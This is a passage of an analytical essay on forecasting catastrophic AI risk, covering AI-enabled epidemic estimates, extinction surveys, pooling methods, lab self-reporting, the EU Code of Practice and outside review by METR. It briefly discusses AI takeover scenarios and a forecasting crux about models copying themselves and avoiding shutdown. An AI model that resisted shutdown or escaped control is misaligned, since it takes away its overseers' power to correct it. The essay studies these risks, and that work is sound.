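| Source | Event | Yearly risk | Risk with more capable AI |
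|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues' experts | People cause an epidemic that kills over 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues' forecasters | People cause an outbreak, perhaps by accident, with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3%, later 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Righetti | A lone attacker or tiny group causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |

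The figures in the last column assume an exam result for the first source, a 25% success rate in a new trial for the second, and Righetti's scenario for the other two. The events also differ, since Righetti's leaves out governments and larger groups but includes epidemics a tenth of the size.

The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's estimates. Most of the remaining difference comes from how much they expected AI to increase the number of people able to carry out an attack. Righetti expected an elevenfold increase, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the median expert reviewer expected a less than fivefold increase, from 75,000 to 350,000. Comparing only the overall risks, 1.0% and 0.6%, wouldn't have revealed this disagreement.

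The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft before they answered, and the institute had recommended the five superforecasters for their work on the 2025 study. Righetti co-wrote that study and the novice trial, and used answers from the study in the model. These sources therefore belong in one group. The reviewers also disagreed far more than the medians suggest. On some parts of the model, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's.

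### What a lab's own finding adds

A lab's announcement that a model has crossed its threshold for biological risk is evidence about one or two of these parts. The lab can test a model months before release and without the filters ordinary users face, so its estimate of what the model can do should count for more than any panel's.

| Part | Who should get most weight |
|---|---|
| Performance on biology tests | The lab, and outside testers with access to its models |
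| Practical help to novices | Whoever has run randomised laboratory trials |
| Whether the model's filters work | The lab and independent testers |
| How many people would try | Intelligence agencies and police |
| Whether an attack would become an epidemic | Biosecurity and public health experts |

An analyst has to convert the finding into a probability before using it. A lab may treat a threshold as crossed because its tests can't rule that out. This is sensible when the harm could be enormous, but it doesn't mean the model is 95% likely to have the ability. If the chance is 30%, the two-state formula gives a risk of 0.66%, less than half the 1.44% it gives at 95%.

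The lab's evidence may also be thin. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices wrote plans for a hypothetical laboratory task. Ten used Beam and ten used another model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Reflection acknowledges that the results aren't statistically significant, and that the trial didn't test laboratory skill or whether the plans would work. Because both groups used AI, the trial also couldn't measure how much either model helped compared with the internet alone.

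A lab's finding about its own filters covers less than the safeguards in the 2025 study. For their 0.4% estimate, the experts assumed a law on screening DNA orders and protection across the AI industry, neither of which one company can provide. If an analyst thinks there is an even chance that those measures will be in place and working, the risk in that scenario is 0.5 × 1.25% + 0.5 × 0.4%, or about 0.8%.

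No test of an AI model can measure how many people want to cause an epidemic. In Righetti's model, the estimated number of people who could carry out an attack has an 18-fold range, and the yearly chance that someone attempts one has an 80-fold range. If the uncertainties about ability and intent are independent, the squared logarithms of their ranges add up to the squared logarithm of the 80-fold range. Knowing the exact number of capable people would then narrow the 80-fold range only to about 27-fold, because 10^√(1.90² − 1.25²) ≈ 27.

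However, people's ability to cause an epidemic may affect whether they try. Righetti assumed that if AI made success much more likely, people without advanced laboratory training would be twice as likely to try. Without that assumption, Righetti's central figures give a risk of about 0.7% instead of 1.0%. A lab that found a model had crossed the threshold would have no evidence for or against that assumption.

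Labs can see some of what their users do. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic found scientists using its Claude model for risky biology research. Such cases can help investigators, but they don't show how many people intend an attack, because Anthropic can see only its own users and someone who makes a dangerous request may have an innocent reason.

Governments are better placed to estimate intent. Righetti notes that public records show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States involving one well-known poison, while some experts believed that more than ten people a year tried or planned to use it. If they are right, the public record misses over 95% of cases. Intelligence agencies may know of some of the unrecorded ones.

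So far, agencies have mostly shared such knowledge as general warnings. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports one from Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service. An analyst can't use a warning in a calculation, but an agency could publish a ratio without revealing any cases. For example, if an agency said that attempts were about three times as common as Righetti assumed, the model's current risk would rise from 0.15% to 0.45%, and the analyst would still use the lab's test results only for what they measured.

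## Probabilities of human extinction, where no track record exists

There is almost no way to test a forecast that AI will wipe out humanity, whereas laboratory trials can test at least part of a forecast about epidemics. If the extinction forecast came true, nobody would be left to score it. Published estimates of the probability range from a small fraction of 1% to 99.99%.

The 2022 tournament produced the most careful estimates of extinction risk. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median AI expert gave 3%. The superforecasters placed more than 90% of the risk after 2050 and put the chance by 2030 at one in a million.

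In May and June 2026, the LEAP panel considered a lesser disaster than extinction, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

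People at AI companies tend to give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports about 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no number but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton says 10–20%, and also says that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

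| Source | Date | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, superforecasters | October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, AI experts | October 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| LEAP, experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
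| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | Over 10% |

All the estimates except Hubinger's are medians. They cover such different events that comparing them directly can mislead. Human survival under the permanent control of machines would count in the AI Impacts survey but not in the tournament's extinction question. The tournament also asked about AI killing 10% of people, which superforecasters put at 2.13% and AI experts at 12%. Mistaking those figures for extinction estimates would overstate the risk by a factor of four to six.

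According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is the chance of a disaster for civilisation as a whole, which many people might survive, though it too is easy to mistake for a forecast of extinction. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, but $100 billion in damage was enough to count as a catastrophe.

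### One set of answers, three summaries

Suppose five people put the risk of extinction at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is 1%, averaging the log-odds gives about 1%, and the arithmetic mean is 12.2%. The first two agree only because the answers are spread evenly. Changing one answer at a time shows how differently the three behave:

| Change | Median | Log-odds average | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
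| None | 1% | 1.0% | 12.2% |
| 50% becomes 90% | 1% | 1.6% | 20.2% |
| 0.01% becomes 0.000001% | 1% | 0.16% | 12.2% |

The mean, like linear pooling, suits someone who thinks that one of the five estimates is correct but doesn't know which. Expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability of extinction, so that person should plan for a risk of 12.2%. The pessimist's 50% supplies 82% of that mean. A one-in-five chance that the pessimist is right would justify that much influence, but the pessimist may have written 50% only to say "I don't know". Even on a panel of a hundred people, adding Yampolskiy would raise the mean by nearly one percentage point, which is more than twice the superforecasters' estimate.

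Using the median assumes that the five answers are noisy estimates of the same quantity, each as likely to be too high as too low. But if the top two answers fell from 10% and 50% to 2% and 3%, the median would stay at 1%, even though most of the reason for alarm would be gone.

When we average log-odds, we assume that people who give tiny probabilities have strong evidence for them. That is a strong assumption about extinction, because nobody has shown that they can tell a probability of 0.01% from one of 0.000001%. In the table, a few extra zeros after the decimal point in one person's estimate lower the result by a factor of six, and an estimate of exactly zero would lower it to zero.

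Estimates this small also depend on the units people answer in. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in X") than in percentages. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters are probably less susceptible. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change their estimates by a factor of a thousand.

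The choice of summary matters with real data too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the AI Impacts survey had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Using the mean instead of the median more than triples the estimate, while switching from the tournament's AI experts to AI Impacts' researchers raises it from 3% to 5%. An analyst should publish both summaries, along with the share of people at or above some round number. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, assuming that machines come to outperform people at every task.

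### Why markets can't price extinction

A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct should trade at about zero whether traders think the chance is 0.1% or 50%, because nobody would be alive to collect.

The opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives to the end of 2100, doesn't help much. At 4% interest, a dollar 74 years from now is worth about 5.5 cents today, so even a trader certain of survival would pay no more than that unless the exchange paid interest on the stake. Few people want to lock up money for that long, so trading would be thin and a single trader could set the price.

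Forecasting sites that award points have the same problem. A site can penalize a forecast of human extinction only if humanity survives. For a forecaster who believes the chance is p and reports q, the expected Brier penalty is therefore (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q is zero. The Brier rule normally rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but here it rewards them all for saying that extinction is impossible.

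Two people can get round the payout problem by settling in advance. The optimist pays the pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist repays it with interest in ten years if humanity has survived. At 4% interest, the ordinary repayment would be $148. A pessimist who puts the risk of extinction at 10% should accept a repayment of up to $164, since there is a 10% chance of never having to make it. That is an interest rate of 5.1%, compared with 4.1% for someone who puts the risk at 1%. The difference of one percentage point is easily less than the allowance a lender makes for the risk that the borrower will default.

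Markets could price smaller disasters, since bettors could still collect afterward. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The outcome would be weak evidence about extinction risk, though, since even forecasters who consider extinction very unlikely can expect accidents on this scale.

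### Shortcuts for deciding whom to believe

In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so trusting whoever did best on those questions does not settle which risk estimate to use.

Scoring may never separate the two camps, because the tournament's most and least worried forecasters agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. People who make the same predictions for 2030 will get the same scores that year, even if they disagree widely about 2100.

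For questions beyond 2030, the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say, hoping that people who understand how well-informed people reason will also reason well. Hadshar reports that the best fifth of AI experts on this measure, only five people, put extinction at 0.24% and the best fifth of superforecasters put it at 0.088%, both far below their groups' medians. Superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts together, so the method may reward knowing the community's opinion rather than the risk.

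Another shortcut is to dismiss experts on the grounds that people who already feared AI chose to study it. This objection has some merit for the tournament, where 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. The audience at a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to a version of AI Impacts' question.

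Selection for alarm is a much less convincing explanation of the AI Impacts survey results. The organisers invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and the invitation didn't mention risk. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. So people who work on AI don't seem to be selected for alarm in the way that people who work on AI risk are.

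If people who have hardly considered a question give the same answer as people who have, 5% may just be what a researcher writes to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI Impacts itself treats the answers as rough guesses that justify a closer look.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. But language models share many of their errors, so their agreement adds little evidence.

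### Two attempts to make the sides agree

The tournament paid participants for persuading others and gave them four months to do it, but few changed their minds, partly because of the format. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the details were forgotten, and that teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames".

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers the less flattering explanation that forecasters who won't face an embarrassing result for decades may look for evidence that confirms their views. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

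In April and May 2023 the institute tried a closer collaboration, with video calls as well as written discussion. It recruited 11 "concerned" experts, through staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community, and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The Forecasting Research Institute gives their median estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

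| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding didn't cause the deadlock.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expects the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points.

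Better questions might do more, but a sceptic has to regard very persuasive evidence as very unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% can think there is at most a 0.6% chance of seeing evidence that would move them to 20%, because that possibility alone would account for their whole estimate (0.6% × 20% = 0.12%).

The two groups did agree that AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. They disagreed about four things that come afterwards:

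- how long AI would take to become far more capable than people at everything
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would still be difficult for such an AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. But when asked about the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of terrible outcomes that included extinction, a collapse in population and widespread misery. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about how quickly AI will bring change.

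They also started from different assumptions. Sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, and argued that survival requires many things to go right. These starting points can produce very different estimates. If extinction requires six things to happen, each with an independent 50% chance, the risk is 1.6%, but if survival requires six things to go right, each with an independent 90% chance, the risk is 47%.

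### Deferring to superforecasters or reporting a range

If general forecasting skill is what counts, superforecasters have the best claim to deference. They had less invested in the answer than people who have built careers on AI risk, and the sceptics in the collaboration worked more than twice as many hours as their opponents. A commenter on its results argued that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good records, that is strong evidence against it. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent extinction, the tournament's superforecasters gave AI the largest share, so deferring to them wouldn't mean ignoring AI.

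However, the forecasters' good records come mostly from geopolitical questions that resolve within about two years. They greatly underestimated AI progress, and some of their long-range answers contradict each other. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because the period before 2100 includes the years before 2070. Since they made this mistake with probabilities around 3%, their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk deserves only modest trust.

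The alternative is to report a range. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training in the same organisation often look at the same data and reach very different conclusions about AI risk. They recommend using forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around one number. Readers can pick whichever end of a range suits them, so the analyst should also say how much weight each end deserves and why.

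An official who sees a 10% chance that the concerned group has the right view would combine the collaboration's final figures, 0.12% and 20%, as 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.1%. Averaging log-odds with the same weights gives 0.2%. The linear average is better here because the groups hold rival views of how the world works rather than separate pieces of evidence. But the institute picked these people because they disagreed, so their figures exaggerate the split among experts in general. The tournament's 0.38% and 3% are a fairer range for literal extinction by 2100, though both predate ChatGPT.

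### What a lab's figure can add

A lab may know from unreleased models that AGI is closer than outsiders think. That evidence bears on one link in the chain, and a survey taken after the tournament allows a rough calculation of how far it should move the total:

| | AGI by 2070 | Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | Overall estimate | Overall if AGI by 2070 is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
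| Superforecasters | 13% | 1% | 0.225% | 0.96% |
| AI experts | 20% | 6% | 2% | 5.8% |

For the superforecasters, AGI by 2070 accounts for 0.13 × 1% = 0.13% of the overall 0.225% extinction risk. Dividing the remaining 0.095% by the 87% chance of no AGI by then gives a risk of about 0.11% in that case. Raising the chance of AGI to 95% would bring the overall risk to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 0.11%, or 0.96%. These figures are approximate because they combine medians and the conditional question covered extinction from any cause.

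News about when AGI will arrive can therefore quadruple the superforecasters' estimate but can't take it above 1%. It also doesn't bring the two groups into agreement. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' falls from nine to six, but the gap in percentage points more than doubles. A lab employee who estimates 10% must be relying on something besides an early date for AGI.

Labs do have private evidence about one other factor, how often their models pursue goals that nobody intended. Suppose the superforecasters' 1% is the product of a 10% chance that AGI would have goals that threaten humanity and a 10% chance that it would then succeed in killing everyone. If a lab's tests justified raising the first probability to 40%, the overall estimate would rise to 4%. The lab's opinion on matters affecting the second, such as whether an AI could reach every remote island, would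 deserve no extra weight.

A lab can help outside forecasters more by publishing its evidence on those links than by announcing an overall probability. Hubinger also said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. That statement could be more useful to outsiders than the 10%, because Hubinger is in a position to know whether it is true.

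## Acting on the estimates: regulators and lab management

A regulator who wants to know how dangerous a new AI model is usually has to ask the company that built it. The company has tested the model, but it could gain or lose a lot of money depending on what the regulator concludes. Outside forecasters have less at stake, but they haven't seen the tests.

### What a lab's statement is worth

A lab's statement that its model is high-risk is stronger evidence than a statement that the model is safe. A lab would like to call its model safe whether or not that is true, because then it can release the model. Admitting high risk usually creates problems for the lab, such as a delay or expensive safeguards, so a lab with a safe model has little reason to do it.

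Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose also that the lab would report the danger half the time if the model were dangerous, and would call a safe model dangerous 5% of the time, by mistake or out of caution. A report of danger is then ten times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it raises the regulator's estimate from 20% to 71%. A report that the model is safe lowers the estimate only to 12%.

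This assumes that labs gain nothing by sounding alarmed, which is doubtful. A warning that a product may be dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Newsroom America mentions Anthropic's recent "blockbuster IPO" in the same article as METR's finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company, which could please shareholders even if it worries officials. A leading lab may also want rules that slow its rivals or that smaller companies can't afford to follow. If such motives led labs to call 25% of safe models dangerous, an admission of danger would raise the regulator's estimate from 20% to only 33%, and an assurance of safety would lower it to 14%.

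The regulator should consider what the lab commits to or risks by making each statement. A chief executive's warning in an interview commits the company to nothing. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold is more believable if it obliges the company to pay for new safeguards. An assurance deserves more weight if someone outside the lab has the same data and could contradict it.

Wording matters most when an estimate is near a threshold, such as the doubling in the pace of progress set out in Anthropic's policy on automated research. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version of the report, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from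 one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic had some reason to write "not yet", since it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But an official who reads that can't tell whether the estimate was 1.97 or 1.2. When a lab reports only which side of a threshold it is on, the regulator should ask for the number and its range.

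### The EU's forecasting requirement

The European Union already asks labs for forecasts. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake produced its safety chapter. Signatories divide severe risks into tiers and, under Measure 1.1(2)(c), estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached.

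If a lab has three tiers for biological weapons, for example, and its most dangerous model is in the second, it has to estimate when it will have a model in the third. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the lab has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also take into account "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers".

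The lab must give its unredacted safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of confirming it. The lab must also reassess the framework at least once a year. The AI Office therefore receives dated in-house forecasts with the reasoning behind them, which outside forecasters rarely get.

The measure has several gaps. Labs may consult outside forecasts but don't have to. A range such as "2027 to 2035" is almost impossible to score. Labs also define their own tiers, so two companies' third tiers may describe different dangers. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects more generally that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms companies still partly define. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind companies' safety claims.

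The AI Office could fix the scoring problem by also asking each lab for the probability that it will exceed its current tier within 12 months, then checking the answer against events at the next yearly assessment. The lab's estimate deserves a good deal of weight because the lab knows what it plans to train.

### Pooling the labs' answers

In March 2026 the Commission held a meeting on pooling labs' answers anonymously. The plan doesn't appear in CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a summary of that July's meeting between signatories and the AI Office.

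Anonymity should make labs more candid, because a lab that expects to reach a dangerous tier next spring may not want rivals to know its schedule or journalists to write about it. Having all the labs answer at once also prevents them from copying one another.

But anonymity hides which lab has the unreleased model and which is guessing. It also prevents anyone from checking whether a particular lab's forecasts come true. And it gives little protection in a small group. If two labs take part and the Commission publishes the average, each can calculate the other's answer.

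A more basic problem is that each lab forecasts its own models. Suppose five labs with identical tiers put their chances of passing the next one by the end of 2027 at 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 80%. A regulator will mostly want to know the chance that at least one lab will pass it, which the median (20%) and the mean (30%) both greatly understate. If the estimates are right, that chance is at least 80%, because one lab alone has an 80% chance. If the labs' results are also independent, it is 1 − (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.20), or about 91%.

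The Commission can avoid this by asking every lab the same question: how likely is it that at least one company will have a model with a stated ability by a stated date? It can then sensibly pool the answers.

Even so, the labs share many errors because they hire from one another, follow the same benchmarks, and all benefit if officials think the risk is low. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five labs provide only about as much information as 1.7 independent forecasters. The AI Office should therefore keep the labs' pooled forecast separate from outside aggregates until it has compared them.

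The labs' answers need to be anonymous only to rivals and the public. The AI Office already receives each lab's framework, so it could keep the names private and publish the forecasts under fixed labels such as "Lab A". Outsiders could then score each lab from year to year, although a big product launch might reveal a lab's identity. Publishing every answer would also show that one lab had said 80%.

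Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains, so an official who doubts a lab's forecast can now ask for the evidence behind it. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

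### Who checks the lab's evidence

Outside reviewers can check evidence that a lab won't publish. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, makes such a review compulsory when a risk report meets two conditions:

- It covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research.
- The public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right.

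The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, must approve them. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct, as long as they protect confidential information.

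These are good terms, but the first condition makes review compulsory only after Anthropic has acknowledged that a model crosses the threshold. A claim that a model is below the threshold needs checking more, and the rule doesn't require a review even if that claim is wrong. This is a real risk, since METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

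The Trust can fill this gap by requesting an outside review of any risk report, a power Anthropic gave it in April (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz notes that the Trust didn't use this power for the August report, and thinks it should at least do so next time. Anthropic has also voluntarily let METR review reports, including the February one, which covered a model Anthropic considered below the threshold.

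According to METR, Anthropic had its veto over that first review because the process was still a pilot. METR wanted future agreements to limit companies to redactions. Even an unused veto may make a reviewer write more cautiously.

The closest equivalent at OpenAI and Google (including DeepMind) is METR's pilot assessment in February and March 2026, which also covered Anthropic and Meta. The four companies had no right to approve the joint report, but each could redact its own non-public information and could have left without the public finding out. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so the four may not be typical of the industry.

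METR openly acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies put pressure on it, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to its conclusions. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has also described how its safety practices fit the EU Code. Regulators can learn from this description what the company intends to do, but an outside reviewer still has to check whether the company does it.

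In October, Anthropic changed its terms, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get employee-like access and that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the details. Six METR researchers get company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

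| METR's work in 2026 | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|
| Joint report on four companies | No approval right, but could redact its own information or leave silently |
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report | Could veto or redact |
| Tests of Claude Opus 5.5 before release | Could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed it off |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October | No veto; redactions only in categories fixed in advance |

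The third row comes from a note that METR (2026) published with its summary of the Opus 5.5 tests. METR did that work unpaid and had ten business days of access to test the model.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. It has too few staff, some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts lab employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal independence standards for accountants. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has.

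The last point is the strongest. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners have legal authority. METR can tell the public that it disagrees with Anthropic, as it did about the July models, but it can't stop a release, so its findings are useful evidence for a regulator but don't replace one.

Even a fully independent reviewer needs specific claims to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify, so the evidence itself should be public. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the company's risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. A forecast with a date, a probability and written resolution criteria would at least give reviewers a claim they could test.

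Governments may eventually do more of this work themselves. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the labs. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise the AI Office on embedded evaluations, and the office has published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Unlike METR, an EU team could call on the AI Office's legal powers if a lab refused to cooperate.

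### When a probability is high enough to act

Suppose that delaying a release to strengthen a model's filters would cost $20 million, and would prevent $1 billion of harm if criminals were otherwise going to misuse the model. If the chance of that misuse is p, going ahead has an expected cost of p × $1 billion. The delay is worthwhile when that is more than $20 million, or in general when:

p > cost of the precaution / loss it would avoid

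The cut-off here is 20/1,000, or 2%. The precaution can be worth taking even if it will probably prove unnecessary, because its burden is small compared with the harm it is meant to prevent.

The loss avoided is only the harm that the precaution would prevent. If rivals are about to release similar models that would cause four-fifths of the harm anyway, the delay avoids only $200 million and the cut-off rises to 10%. Each lab can reason this way about the others, so all of them may take a risk that none would have taken alone. A regulator that can delay every lab at once prevents more of the harm, so it should act at a lower probability than a single lab would.

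Labs call this reasoning *marginal risk*. Under Anthropic's policy, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve a risk report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. According to CADE's summary, the AI Office wants companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

A lab may also count only the harm it would have to pay for. If that were a tenth of the $1 billion, its private cut-off would be 20%. Before accepting a lab's cut-off, a regulator should therefore ask which costs and losses the lab counted.

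### When the estimates fall on either side of the line

Suppose the lab puts the chance of misuse at 0.5% and an outside panel puts it at 3%. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 1.75% and log-odds pooling gives about 1.2%. Both are below the 2% cut-off, so an official who looked only at the combined estimate would allow the release, even though the panel's estimate is above the cut-off.

That decision depends heavily on the weights. The pooled estimate passes 2% once the panel gets more than 60% of the weight under linear pooling, or about 77% under log-odds pooling. Few track records are good enough to show whether a panel should get 50% or 65% of the weight.

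It is usually better to find out which source is right. Suppose there is an even chance that each estimate is correct, and compare the expected costs:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release now | $17.5 million |
| Delay and strengthen the filters | $20 million |
| Run a test that is right 80% of the time, then decide | $15 million, plus the cost of the test |
| Run a perfect test, then decide | $12.5 million, plus the cost of the test |

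If the 80% test supports the panel's estimate, the risk becomes 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 2.5%, and the lab should delay. If it supports the lab's estimate, the risk becomes 1%, and the lab should release. Each result is equally likely, so the expected cost is half of $20 million plus half of $10 million, or $15 million. The test is therefore worth up to $2.5 million, even though its result may be wrong.

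In the example, the test could change the decision because the 2% cut-off lies between the lab's estimate and the panel's, which differ by a factor of six. If both estimates had been below 2%, or both above it, neither test result could have changed the decision. A lab and a panel don't need a test when their estimates are on the same side of the cut-off, even if they disagree by a factor of ten.

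The best test is one whose result the two sides predict differently. If the panel thinks a model would help novices in a laboratory and the company doesn't, they need a trial with novices, because another written exam won't settle the disagreement. A quicker option is to show a few of the panel's forecasters the company's confidential results.

Waiting for a result is a temporary precaution. It matters most when the release can't be undone, as when a company lets anyone download a model. In the example, the test and the wait are worthwhile if together they cost less than $2.5 million. A company that can withdraw the model later could instead release it to a limited group of customers while the test runs.

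Any such precaution should have an end date and state in writing which test result would lift it. Otherwise a lab can run a weak test to get past the deadline, or an official can keep a model off the market indefinitely without making a decision. For some risks, such as human extinction, no test will be available in time, and the official has to choose how much weight to give each source and defend that choice publicly.

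A rule like this is also open to abuse. A rival could submit very high forecasts to delay a lab's product, and the lab could lower its own estimate to just below the cut-off. To limit this, the regulator should name in advance which outside sources count and have a reviewer check any in-house estimate just below the cut-off.

### A procedure for labs and regulators

The same procedure works for a lab's managers and for a regulator. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and the EU Code calls for a reassessment at least yearly, so the procedure could be repeated on either schedule.

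1. **Record the forecasts before the results.** Before testing starts, the lab writes down its probabilities and gives a dated copy to a reviewer or the regulator. The regulator collects outside forecasts on the same questions at the same time. Most questions should be ones that will resolve within the cycle, such as a model's score on a dangerous-skills test.

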